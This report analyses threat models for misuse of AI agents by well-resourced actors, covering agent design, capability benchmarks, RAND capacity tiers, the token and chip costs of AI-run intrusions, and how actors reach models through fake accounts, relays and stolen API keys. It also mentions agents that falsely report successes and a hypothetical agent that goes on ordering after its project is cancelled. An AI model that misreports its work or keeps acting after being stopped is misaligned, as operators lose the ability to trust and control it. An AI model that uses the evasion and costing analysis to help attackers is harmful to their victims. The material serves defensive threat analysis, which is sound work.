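# Misuse of AI agents by well-resourced actors: threat models and controls

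## What a persistent, tool-connected AI system is

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result, and chooses again. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent continues until it reaches its goal or gets stuck. It can open websites, run programs, send messages and pay for things. An agent that keeps records between sessions can work on one task for weeks. Most people use agents for ordinary work, such as writing software, but an intelligence agency could use them to monitor dissidents, and a criminal group could use them for fraud. A well-resourced actor has the money, staff and time to sustain such a campaign for months. It is harder to stop than an amateur because it can buy its own hardware and hire its own engineers, which lets it get around many safeguards.

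No agreed test determines when a system counts as an agent. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the more complex its goal, the more open-ended its environment, the more it makes and revises its own plans, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person. In the report's hacking example, a chatbot that suggests tactics to a human hacker scores low on direct action because the human must act on them. A system that could carry out a whole intrusion from one high-level instruction would score high on all four measures. Direct action matters most for a threat model because it removes the people whose skill, wages and scruples used to limit what an organisation could do.

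### Six parts and one loop

The model is the trained network itself. Without other software, it can only take in text and produce text. The harness, which Toner and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that turns the model's output into commands, feeds the results back, stores notes and, in larger systems, divides the work among many agents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes a trial at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. Starting from an empty folder, the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop.

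The operator is whoever runs the system, and the aim is the instruction they write. Persistent memory means records outside the model that later sessions or other agents can read, which can be as simple as a plain text file. Actuators are whatever the system uses to change the world, such as a command line, a bank account, a drone or a laboratory robot. A system can have physical effects without a robot. Toner and colleagues point out that a bot managing a shop's inventory entirely over the internet can still hire people and have goods delivered to an address.

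Computing power is the sixth part. Each turn of the loop runs the model again (called inference, as opposed to training), either on chips the operator owns or rents or through a developer's paid service. The operator therefore keeps paying for as long as the system runs, and heavy use can be expensive. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on coding agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

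Suppose a shop wants an agent to buy the printer paper it sells as cheaply as possible for a month. The owner writes the aim, which is to keep at least 20 boxes in stock, buy when the price is low and spend at most $600. At six each morning the harness starts a session and gives the model the aim, the notes from earlier days and a list of tools. One morning, the model first outputs a request for the day's prices at four suppliers, and the harness fetches them. The model then outputs a request for the stock count, which is 31. The notes show that prices have fallen for three days. The shop sells two boxes a day, so its 11 spare boxes will last about five days. The model outputs a decision to wait and a note recording the prices, the count and the reason. The harness saves the note and ends the session. Five days later the count is 21, and the model outputs an order, which the harness places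 with the cheapest supplier through the shop's account.

Suppose the power fails on day twelve. The model stores none of the work, because its parameters do not change while it runs and each session starts blank except for the text that the harness supplies. The notes are still on the disk, so when the power returns, the harness loads them into a new session and the work continues from the last line. Persistent memory lets the system resume its work, but it needs an actuator to act, in this case a supplier account with a payment card. Without the account, the system could only tell the owner that paper is cheap today.

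If the power fails after an order goes out but before the note about it is saved to disk, the agent will find low stock and no record of an order in its next session, and will buy the paper again. To prevent this, a careful builder has the harness record each order before placing it and check the supplier's order list after every restart. Long runs depend on a lot of engineering like this, which is one reason staff and time matter to an operator as well as money.

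Because the aim and the notes are kept outside the model, the owner could switch to another company's model halfway through the month and lose little. A malicious operator could do the same. If a developer closes that operator's account, the operator loses access to the model but keeps the notes.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Anthropic has run an experiment similar to the paper-buying example. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the company had Claude manage an office vending machine for a month, choosing the stock and setting prices with the aim of making a profit. Claude found suppliers for the speciality drinks employees wanted. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to anyone who asked, offered to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and lost money over the month. A later version,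 with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

That is an accident, because the operator wanted something harmless and the system failed to deliver it. In misuse, the system does something harmful that the operator wants. In loss of control, the system keeps pursuing something that the operator did not ask for or no longer wants, and the operator cannot stop it. For the paper-buying agent, an accident might be ordering twice after a power cut. Misuse might be the owner having it buy up all the paper in town under false names to ruin a competitor. Loss of control might be the agent continuing to order after the owner has cancelled the project, through accounts the owner does not know about.

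Accidents and misuse need different remedies. Operators who fear accidents will pay for better testing, spending limits and an off switch because they bear the losses themselves. Operators intent on misuse will remove any safeguard that gets in their way, so controls on misuse have to come from others, such as the company that sells the chips, the developer that serves the model, the bank that moves the money or the intended victim. Better reliability makes accidents rarer, but it also makes harmful operators more effective.

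Real cases do not always fit into a single category. Gardhouse and colleagues note how easily users could manipulate the vending agent, in which case outsiders turn a system against its operator. An operator who builds a system to survive other people's attempts to shut it down may also find it hard to shut down. Still, a threat model of well-resourced actors is a model of misuse, and accidents and loss of control matter to it mainly where they change what an operator would risk trying.

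### From a 2018 warning to tasks that take a working day

The idea of a goal-seeking machine is old. In 1950 Claude Shannon demonstrated a metal mouse that learned its way through a maze by trial and error. The worry about misuse took its modern form in February 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper by replacing skilled labour, make some new attacks possible, and make attacks in general better targeted and harder to trace. Language-model agents arrived in 2023 as hobby projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which wrapped a harness around a chatbot's model so that a user could give it a goal instead of a question. Toner and colleagues recall that these agents got stuck far more often than not. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave a version of AutoGPT the aim of destroying humanity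 and named it ChaosGPT. It ran some web searches about weapons and posted on Twitter, but did little else. A year later, at the Georgetown workshop, a commercial agent was asked to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch and reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which agents did most of the hands-on work.

ChaosGPT had a harness, a file for notes, a few actuators and an extremely harmful aim, but its model was not good enough to use them. The underlying reason, according to Toner and colleagues, is that an agent with some chance of failing at every step fails far more often on long tasks than on short ones. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot recover from an error, finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. The length of task an agent can finish is therefore a fair measure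 of how far the technology has come.

The usual yardstick comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record by the research group METR. METR times skilled professionals on more than a hundred software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), lists the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT; four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

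By then the task set was nearing the limit of what it could measure. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and estimated it at around 16 hours, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Later models are stronger still. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

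For intrusion, the better guide is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or almost threefold per year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends.

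How much of this carries over to real work is disputed. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that the graph covers only software tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam, goes further and compares the benchmark with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of agents.

| Tasks | Success rate | Human time the task takes |
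|---|---|---|
| METR's test suite, Claude Mythos Preview | 50% | about 16 hours |
| METR's test suite, Claude Mythos Preview | 80% | about 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 46% | 2 to 4 hours |
| OpenAI's research work, October 2026 | 35% | 4 to 8 hours |
| OpenAI's research work, as adjusted by Naam | 80% | about 16 minutes |
| Google's internal work | 80% | about 9 minutes |

METR acknowledges most of the reasons for the gap. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while office work is messier and harder to grade. But the internal figures are also rising quickly. TechRadar reports that in March, OpenAI's agents finished only 23% of the two-to-four-hour assignments and 13% of the longer ones.

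The row an analyst should use depends on how much a failure would harm the operator. A fraudster who loses nothing when an attempt fails can accept a success rate of 50% or much lower. A spy service needs a rate far above 80% if one mistake would expose the whole operation. Retrying helps less than it seems to. METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near the limit of its ability, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries would therefore raise its success rate on such tasks from about half to two thirds.

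The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people also misread it as the length of time an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, and an operator can keep them running on one task after another for as long as the operator can pay for it. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The low numbers in the table are therefore less reassuring than they look, because a good deal of harmful work, such as reading the messages of a thousand dissidents, can be divided into short tasks.

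METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A threat model that relies on a particular task length should be dated, and its owner should expect to revise it within months.

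### The order of the analyst's questions

An analyst can take the problems in the order in which the actor would have to solve them. The analyst first establishes who the actor is, what they want, and what they could already do without AI, since the agents account only for the difference (the uplift). The next consideration is the actor's budget, which puts some operations out of reach and makes others trivial. The actor then needs a model, and can either buy access from a developer or download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run without the developer's involvement. After that, the system's memory determines whether the operation survives interruptions and learns from its failures. The harm is then limited by the system's actuators, the tools through which it acts, so a system that can only read and write email poses a different threat from one with access to a power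 station.

Discussing controls is worthwhile only at this point, because each control works by denying the operator one of these things, and a control on something the actor already has is wasted. In the last step, the analyst tests the proposed controls by working out what a specific actor with a specific budget would do next when faced with them.

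## Describing the actor and costing the operation

A threat model needs to specify the size of the adversary's operation. "A hostile state" could mean one officer working for a week or a thousand people working for years, and a defence that stops the officer may not even slow the larger group. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, was written to help AI companies protect their models from theft, and RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies for it. The report sorts operations into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). The figures for each tier describe roughly the largest operation that belongs in it.

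| Tier | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional knowledge | several days | $1,000 | nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | several weeks | $10,000 | personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to the organisation |
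| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | state infrastructure and access built up over decades |

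The tiers apply to operations, and their titles are only examples of who might run them. A capable hacker group is running an OC2 operation when it sweeps the internet for easy victims. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of their projects are run at OC5. An analyst protecting a mid-sized drone manufacturer from a major intelligence service should therefore plan for OC4, unless there is reason to think the firm is among that service's few top priorities.

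RAND's OC3 category includes both a disgruntled senior researcher and a ten-person criminal crew. The researcher has far less money and expertise than the crew but already has access to the building and the files. RAND groups them together because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures differ.

The budget column is least reliable for states. Security specialists often rate an attack by the price of its parts, such as $500,000 for a tool that breaks into a popular web browser. RAND points out that a state which built such a tool for an earlier operation pays much less to use it again. A state can therefore do more with a given budget than a criminal group that has to buy everything new.

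### Aim, patience, exposure and secrecy

An actor's resources limit what it can do, but its choices also depend on its aim, patience, tolerance of exposure and need for secrecy. Actors differ widely on all four, as the cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show. The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

An actor's aim determines whether its victims are interchangeable. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to leak it unless paid, collected login credentials in bulk and attacked whichever companies those credentials gave access to. A Russian espionage group wanted particular people, especially Ukrainian officials and makers of military drones. To reach some of them while they were hotel guests, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel wi-fi. The espionage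 group needs a high success rate per target and will spend more on each attempt than the criminals, who can tolerate a low one.

Patience is how long the actor will keep funding an operation without results. In one breach, ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America in which intruders broke in manually, looked around for about a day, and then went quiet for two weeks before installing an agent. RAND notes that most of the advanced intruders of the kind states employ stay in a network for years before being discovered.

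Exposure means that others learn who the actor is, while secrecy means that the victim does not learn of the operation. An extortionist has to tell the victim about the theft to get paid, but risks prison if the police learn his name. A spy service is in nearly the opposite position, because it loses its source once the victim notices, but a public accusation seldom sends anyone to prison. The Russian group set up its tools so that the owners of hijacked messaging accounts would not notice anyone reading their messages. One ShinyHunters affiliate ran a shop for stolen payment-card records on a domain that imitated the French national police, which suggests either a high tolerance of exposure or poor judgement.

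An actor's fear of exposure and its need for secrecy affect which controls can work. An actor that fears exposure will not open an account with an AI developer under its own name. One that needs secrecy may avoid the developer's service altogether, since the developer can inspect the traffic and warn the victims.

An analyst might record that the Russian group wants intelligence on Ukraine's government and drone suppliers, from specific targets. The group can wait for months and tolerate being named, but it needs secrecy for as long as an account is yielding mail. The analyst might rate it OC4, mainly because of its probable sponsor. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The analyst might have chosen OC3 based on the visible effort alone, which was a few operators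 with heavily automated tools and more than 20 targets.

### Skill as a clue to the actor

Investigators have long used the quality of an attack to infer what kind of organisation was behind it. They took elaborate tools and a wide range of techniques to mean a large, skilled staff, and therefore a state.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tested part of that reasoning on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and obtained 13,873 observations. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They added these because multiplying them would give zero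 to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet.

Neither technical skill nor the number of techniques used predicted the risk score well. Technical skill was itself part of the score, so it was removed before the comparison, and its correlation with the remainder was 0.28. The correlation for the number of techniques was 0.27. Squaring these correlations shows that each trait accounts for only 7% to 8% of the variation in risk. The only actor with a score of 100 ran the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out for its harness, which let the model carry out a long chain of steps and decide what to do next.

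The stage of the attack at which people wanted help was a better marker. Most used Claude to prepare, by writing malicious programs or disguising them. Only 54 accounts used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

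It is less clear how far this applies to well-resourced actors. The sample includes only actors who used Claude and were careless or unlucky enough to get caught, so it has no agencies that run their own models. Leaving out the most careful actors would also tend to weaken any link between skill and risk. The score measures how worrying the model's help was and is not meant to forecast whether an attack would succeed.

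Anthropic's September report concluded that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. A political activist using stolen access keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic judged that any of these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable, they show that a lone operator can now look like a state, but not how often this happens.

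Experts already disagree over individual cases. In late October 2026 CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days with ARTEX, a freely available harness for AI agents that hack. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* quotes a Google analyst who called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated amateurs. CrowdStrike judged that one person was probably behind an earlier ARTEX campaign, against South Korean financial institutions.

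RAND's tiers still work for estimating capability from resources, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the definitions unchanged. However, an analyst should now read the staffing column as an amount of work rather than a headcount. CrowdStrike's head of counter-adversary operations said that an intruder at a keyboard issues up to 40 commands an hour, while the offensive AI tool ARTEX could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). By that crude measure, one person controlling ARTEX can issue as many commands as 37 people at keyboards. Many of those commands achieve nothing, because the agents still fail and report successes that never happened, as researchers at the security firm Check Point found (Infosecurity Magazine, *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, 2026).

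The last column of the table is less out of date than the others, because agents cannot give a criminal group legal immunity or a tap on a national telephone network. Signs of either are much stronger evidence of a state actor than clever code is.

### The price of one intrusion

The Vapor Panda campaign also provides a rare figure for how many tokens such agents use. Help Net Security reports that in one intrusion, the agents that planned the work used about 1.4 billion input tokens. That is roughly a billion English words, but it counts repeated text, because the harness resends the accumulated notes and results to the model at every step. If each call carried 100,000 tokens, the total would be 14,000 calls.

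Caching can greatly reduce the cost of this repetition, because the provider stores its processed form of a text and charges much less when the same text is sent again. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer whose models did most of Vapor Panda's work, prices a cached token at about a thirtieth of a new one. DeepSeek also halves its prices outside peak hours, which coincide with the Chinese working day, so an operator saves money by running the agents at night.

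It is unclear which DeepSeek model the group used. An FBI alert about ARTEX, issued on 13 November, found that attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). V4 Flash is therefore the better guess, and the larger, more expensive V4 Pro is the alternative. At September 2026 rates, 1,400 million new tokens on Flash cost 1,400 × $0.22 = $308 off-peak. The costs for the other combinations are as follows.

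| Share of input cached | V4 Flash, off-peak | V4 Flash, peak | V4 Pro, off-peak | V4 Pro, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $308 | $616 | $924 | $1,848 |
| 90% | $40 | $79 | $120 | $240 |
| All | $10 | $20 | $31 | $62 |

No real run could match the bottom row, because all text is new the first time the agent reads it. An agent that rereads a long record and adds a little at each step might come close to the middle row. A harness that keeps rewriting its notes would lose much of the saving.

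These prices exclude the agents' output, which CrowdStrike's figure does not cover. Output costs three times as much per token as new input. If the agents wrote one token for every 20 they read, the output would add $46 to $92 on Flash, more than the input would cost with 90% of it cached.

Other estimates are of the same order. Check Point's researchers found ARTEX agents running large-scale attacks for a few hundred dollars. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), AISI reports a median cost of $168 per completed run by GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, with no safeguards on the model and no defenders. That amount covers a complete run by one of the strongest models in existence, while the $308 estimate would cover only the planning, on a cheap model. At $168 a run, OC1's $1,000 ceiling covers five runs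 and OC3's $1 million ceiling covers nearly 6,000.

Some operators pay nothing for inference because they use stolen access keys. The Vanguard USA's article on the FBI alert also covers a campaign, found by Amazon, in which thieves used stolen keys to run inference that helped them find more keys. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker used a victim's key to run further attacks for about three weeks. A small known budget is therefore weak evidence that an operation will be small.

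### From tokens to chips

A dollar estimate depends on one company's price list, which can change overnight. An estimate in arithmetic operations (FLOP) lasts longer, and it indicates what an operator would need to run the model privately. The usual approximation is:

compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter in use and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. The formula counts active parameters because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

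DeepSeek's V3 model has 37 billion active parameters, so planning one intrusion with it takes 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10⁹), or about 10²⁰ FLOP. Planning two hundred takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP. However, V3 was out of date by October 2026. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, lists 13 billion active parameters for V4 Flash and 49 billion for V4 Pro.

Converting FLOP to chip-hours requires assumptions about a chip's peak speed and the share of that speed software achieves. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at 16-bit precision, and software might achieve 40% of that. One chip-hour then provides 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If software achieved 20% instead, the hours in the table would double.

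| Model | Active parameters | FLOP, one intrusion | Chip-hours, one intrusion | FLOP, 200 intrusions | Chip-hours, 200 intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash | 13 billion | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 25 | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 5,100 |
| V3 | 37 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 72 | 2.1 × 10²² | 14,400 |
| V4 Pro | 49 billion | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 95 | 2.7 × 10²² | 19,100 |

Nineteen chips running V4 Flash could do the planning for 200 intrusions in 11 days. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, which is also an assumption, rental would cost about $15,000. Even the largest figure in the table is less than 0.3% of 10²⁵ FLOP, the training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

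This arithmetic leaves out the minimum number of chips needed to hold the whole model, including the parameters that are idle for a given token. V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters in total, which take up 284 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four chips would barely hold the model, and a standard server with eight is the realistic minimum. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need three such servers.

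The estimate also omits several things that would raise it and one, caching, that would lower it. It counts only the planning agents' input, not their output, the worker agents that carried out the plans, or a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The formula also ignores attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention requires more computation as the text gets longer, and the amount can be considerable when an agent rereads hundreds of thousands of tokens. Caching reduces the total because the system does not recompute text it has stored. With 90% of the input cached, the computation would fall by about 90%.

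Multiplying by 200 probably gives too high a figure. CrowdStrike estimated that Vapor Panda got into about 140 of its targets, but confirmed further activity inside only nine. Most of the others may have taken far fewer tokens than the intrusion CrowdStrike singled out. The figures all exclude salaries, servers for the attack, and the cost of training the model, which DeepSeek had already paid.

### How fast the price falls

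These prices will soon be out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In one of its examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

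If the 13-fold trend applied to AISI's simulated network, a run that costs $168 now would cost $13 in December 2027 and $1 a year after that. At this rate, the cost would fall tenfold in about 11 months. Each of RAND's budget ceilings is ten or a hundred times the one below it, so an operation whose only expense was tokens would drop from an OC2 budget to an OC1 budget in less than a year.

That extrapolation calls for care for two reasons. First, the trend follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, but the price of any one product can go up. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash output from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens at peak hours, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more*. Second, the benchmark stays fixed while the owners of a well-run network can use the same cheap models to find and repair weaknesses, so the score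 an intruder needs will rise. The extrapolation is safest for neglected targets, such as small firms and public bodies that rarely update their systems.

### What a large budget still buys

For a state, the cost of tokens is already trivial. RAND cites estimates that North Korea spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations. At $308 each, the lower figure would pay for planning 1.3 million intrusions, far more than there are targets worth attacking. The advantage of a large budget therefore has to come from something other than buying more tokens.

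An actor with more staff can run more campaigns at once. Vapor Panda's agents chose most of their own commands, but a person still stepped in at decision points, and one person can follow only so many intrusions closely. Developers' request limits also constrain scale. DeepSeek allows 2,500 simultaneous requests for V4 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro, so a very large operation needs additional accounts or its own machines.

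The tiers differ again in whether they can afford private hosting. At the assumed $3 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server for V4 Flash costs about $210,000 a year, and three servers for V4 Pro cost about $630,000. An OC2 operator cannot afford either. A criminal syndicate with $1 million could afford either one, though the larger installation would take most of its budget. The developer cannot switch off a privately hosted model or log its traffic. Vapor Panda may already have cut its costs by running models in its own environment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

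Money also buys better models. In August 2026, OpenAI charged $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced model, about 23 times the peak price of V4 Flash. If input tokens were also about 23 times as expensive, the planning for one intrusion would cost about $14,000 without caching. That is more than an OC2 operator's budget and about 0.14% of an OC4 operator's.

Training a custom model takes relatively little computing power. Training requires roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as reading does, so further training of V4 Flash on a billion tokens would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the same as planning two intrusions. It is harder to find engineers who can do it well and good examples for the model to learn from. An agency with detailed records of its own past operations already has such examples, which others cannot buy.

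Some work still needs people with particular skills. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of AI companies' technical secrets were most concerned about human intelligence, such as bribing an employee or placing a spy among job applicants. In 2024, RAND's experts judged that eight of 38 methods for stealing a model were likely out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Those ratings predate current agents, and some of the eight may have become easier. Agents do little to reduce the cost of breaking into a guarded building, and they don't lower the price of a drone or a laboratory robot, which an operator has to buy and maintain.

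Time may be the hardest of these advantages to copy. When Vapor Panda attacked a Greek government body in October 2026, its operator gave the agents a staff directory and login keys taken from the organisation's mail server in 2022, and another key that the operator said came from a May 2024 leak. The old keys still worked, and the agents used them to read officials' mail and reach the internal network. A newcomer with the same software and token budget would have had to find another way in.

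## Finding out how the actor gets a capable model

The actor needs a model before it can use its token budget. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so to use one the actor has to open an account under a false name, go through a reseller or steal a paying customer's credentials. The actor can instead hold its own copy of a model, which no developer can switch off. To get one, it can download an open-weight model, imitate a closed one through distillation, steal a closed model's trained parameters (the weights) or train a model from scratch.

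### Accounts under a false identity

A well-resourced actor can easily afford false accounts, which cost the ordinary price of the service plus whatever is needed to disguise them, such as throwaway email addresses and payment cards. Anthropic does not serve China, yet it found that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests. Spread evenly, that is fewer than six requests per account per day, which looks like ordinary customer use.

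Such an account gives access to the developer's best public model, with its safeguards on. The safeguards seem to matter, since only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report, a distillation campaign, involved Fable or Mythos, the company's strongest models. But Anthropic may have missed other cases, and it offers Mythos only to organisations it has checked (trusted access), which could also help explain the low number.

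The developer can read every request and ban the account that sent it, but banning accounts in batches achieves little if the actor has more. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and remove them together. It can also require proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a barred country. This makes it harder for the actor to hide, though a state can issue real passports for invented identities.

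### Reseller relays

A relay obtains model access in bulk and charges customers to pass on their requests, so the actor does not have to run false accounts. Many of the operations in Anthropic's report depended on Chinese relays. One such operation was a network of fake dating apps whose Claude-run personas sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks.

Google's threat researchers call the criminal version "LLM Mixers" and found them charging $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. One of them, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

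Customers cannot be sure which model they are getting. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group in Anthropic's report, advertised cheap Claude access, sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials. Moonshot answered some Kimi users with Claude's output without telling them. Anthropic judges that one of these users was likely affiliated with China's military. That user had loaded surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. The data reached Anthropic, an American company, even though the user had chosen a Chinese model.

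A relay can also read everything its customers send. Some relays save the exchanges and sell them as training data, and Anthropic found that the Chinese developer MiniMax had set up a relay through a shell company, apparently to collect such data. A spy service that used a relay would reveal its targets to the relay's operator. The model's developer sees the same requests but not which customer sent them. If it shuts the relay's accounts, it cuts off every customer at once, at least until they find another relay.

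### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret string that software sends to a paid model service to show whose account to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at the owner's expense. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, Google regards the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers for attackers, and a stolen key removes it. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several such thefts in 2026. In some, the charges passed $100,000 in a day, and the worst reached $1 million before the thieves lost access.

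One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, or almost $2 a call. We estimated above that planning one intrusion with GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $14,000, so $1 million would cover the planning of about 70 intrusions.

Thieves who use a stolen key heavily tend to lose it sooner than those who use it lightly. Anthropic's report describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties entirely on stolen keys, rotating among the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. A patient actor would do the same. A state would value stolen keys mainly as cover, because the developer's records would point to the wrong customer.

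Know-your-customer checks do little here, since the customer is genuine. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) relays CrowdStrike's account of a May 2026 campaign in which an intruder gained administrator rights in a cloud account and filled in the form the provider required before unlocking its models. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes. Leaving AI services switched off is no protection either, because in several of Mandiant's cases the thieves switched them on. Hard spending limits and alerts about newly enabled services would help more, but they depend on the victim or the cloud provider, and the model's developer may never hear of the theft.

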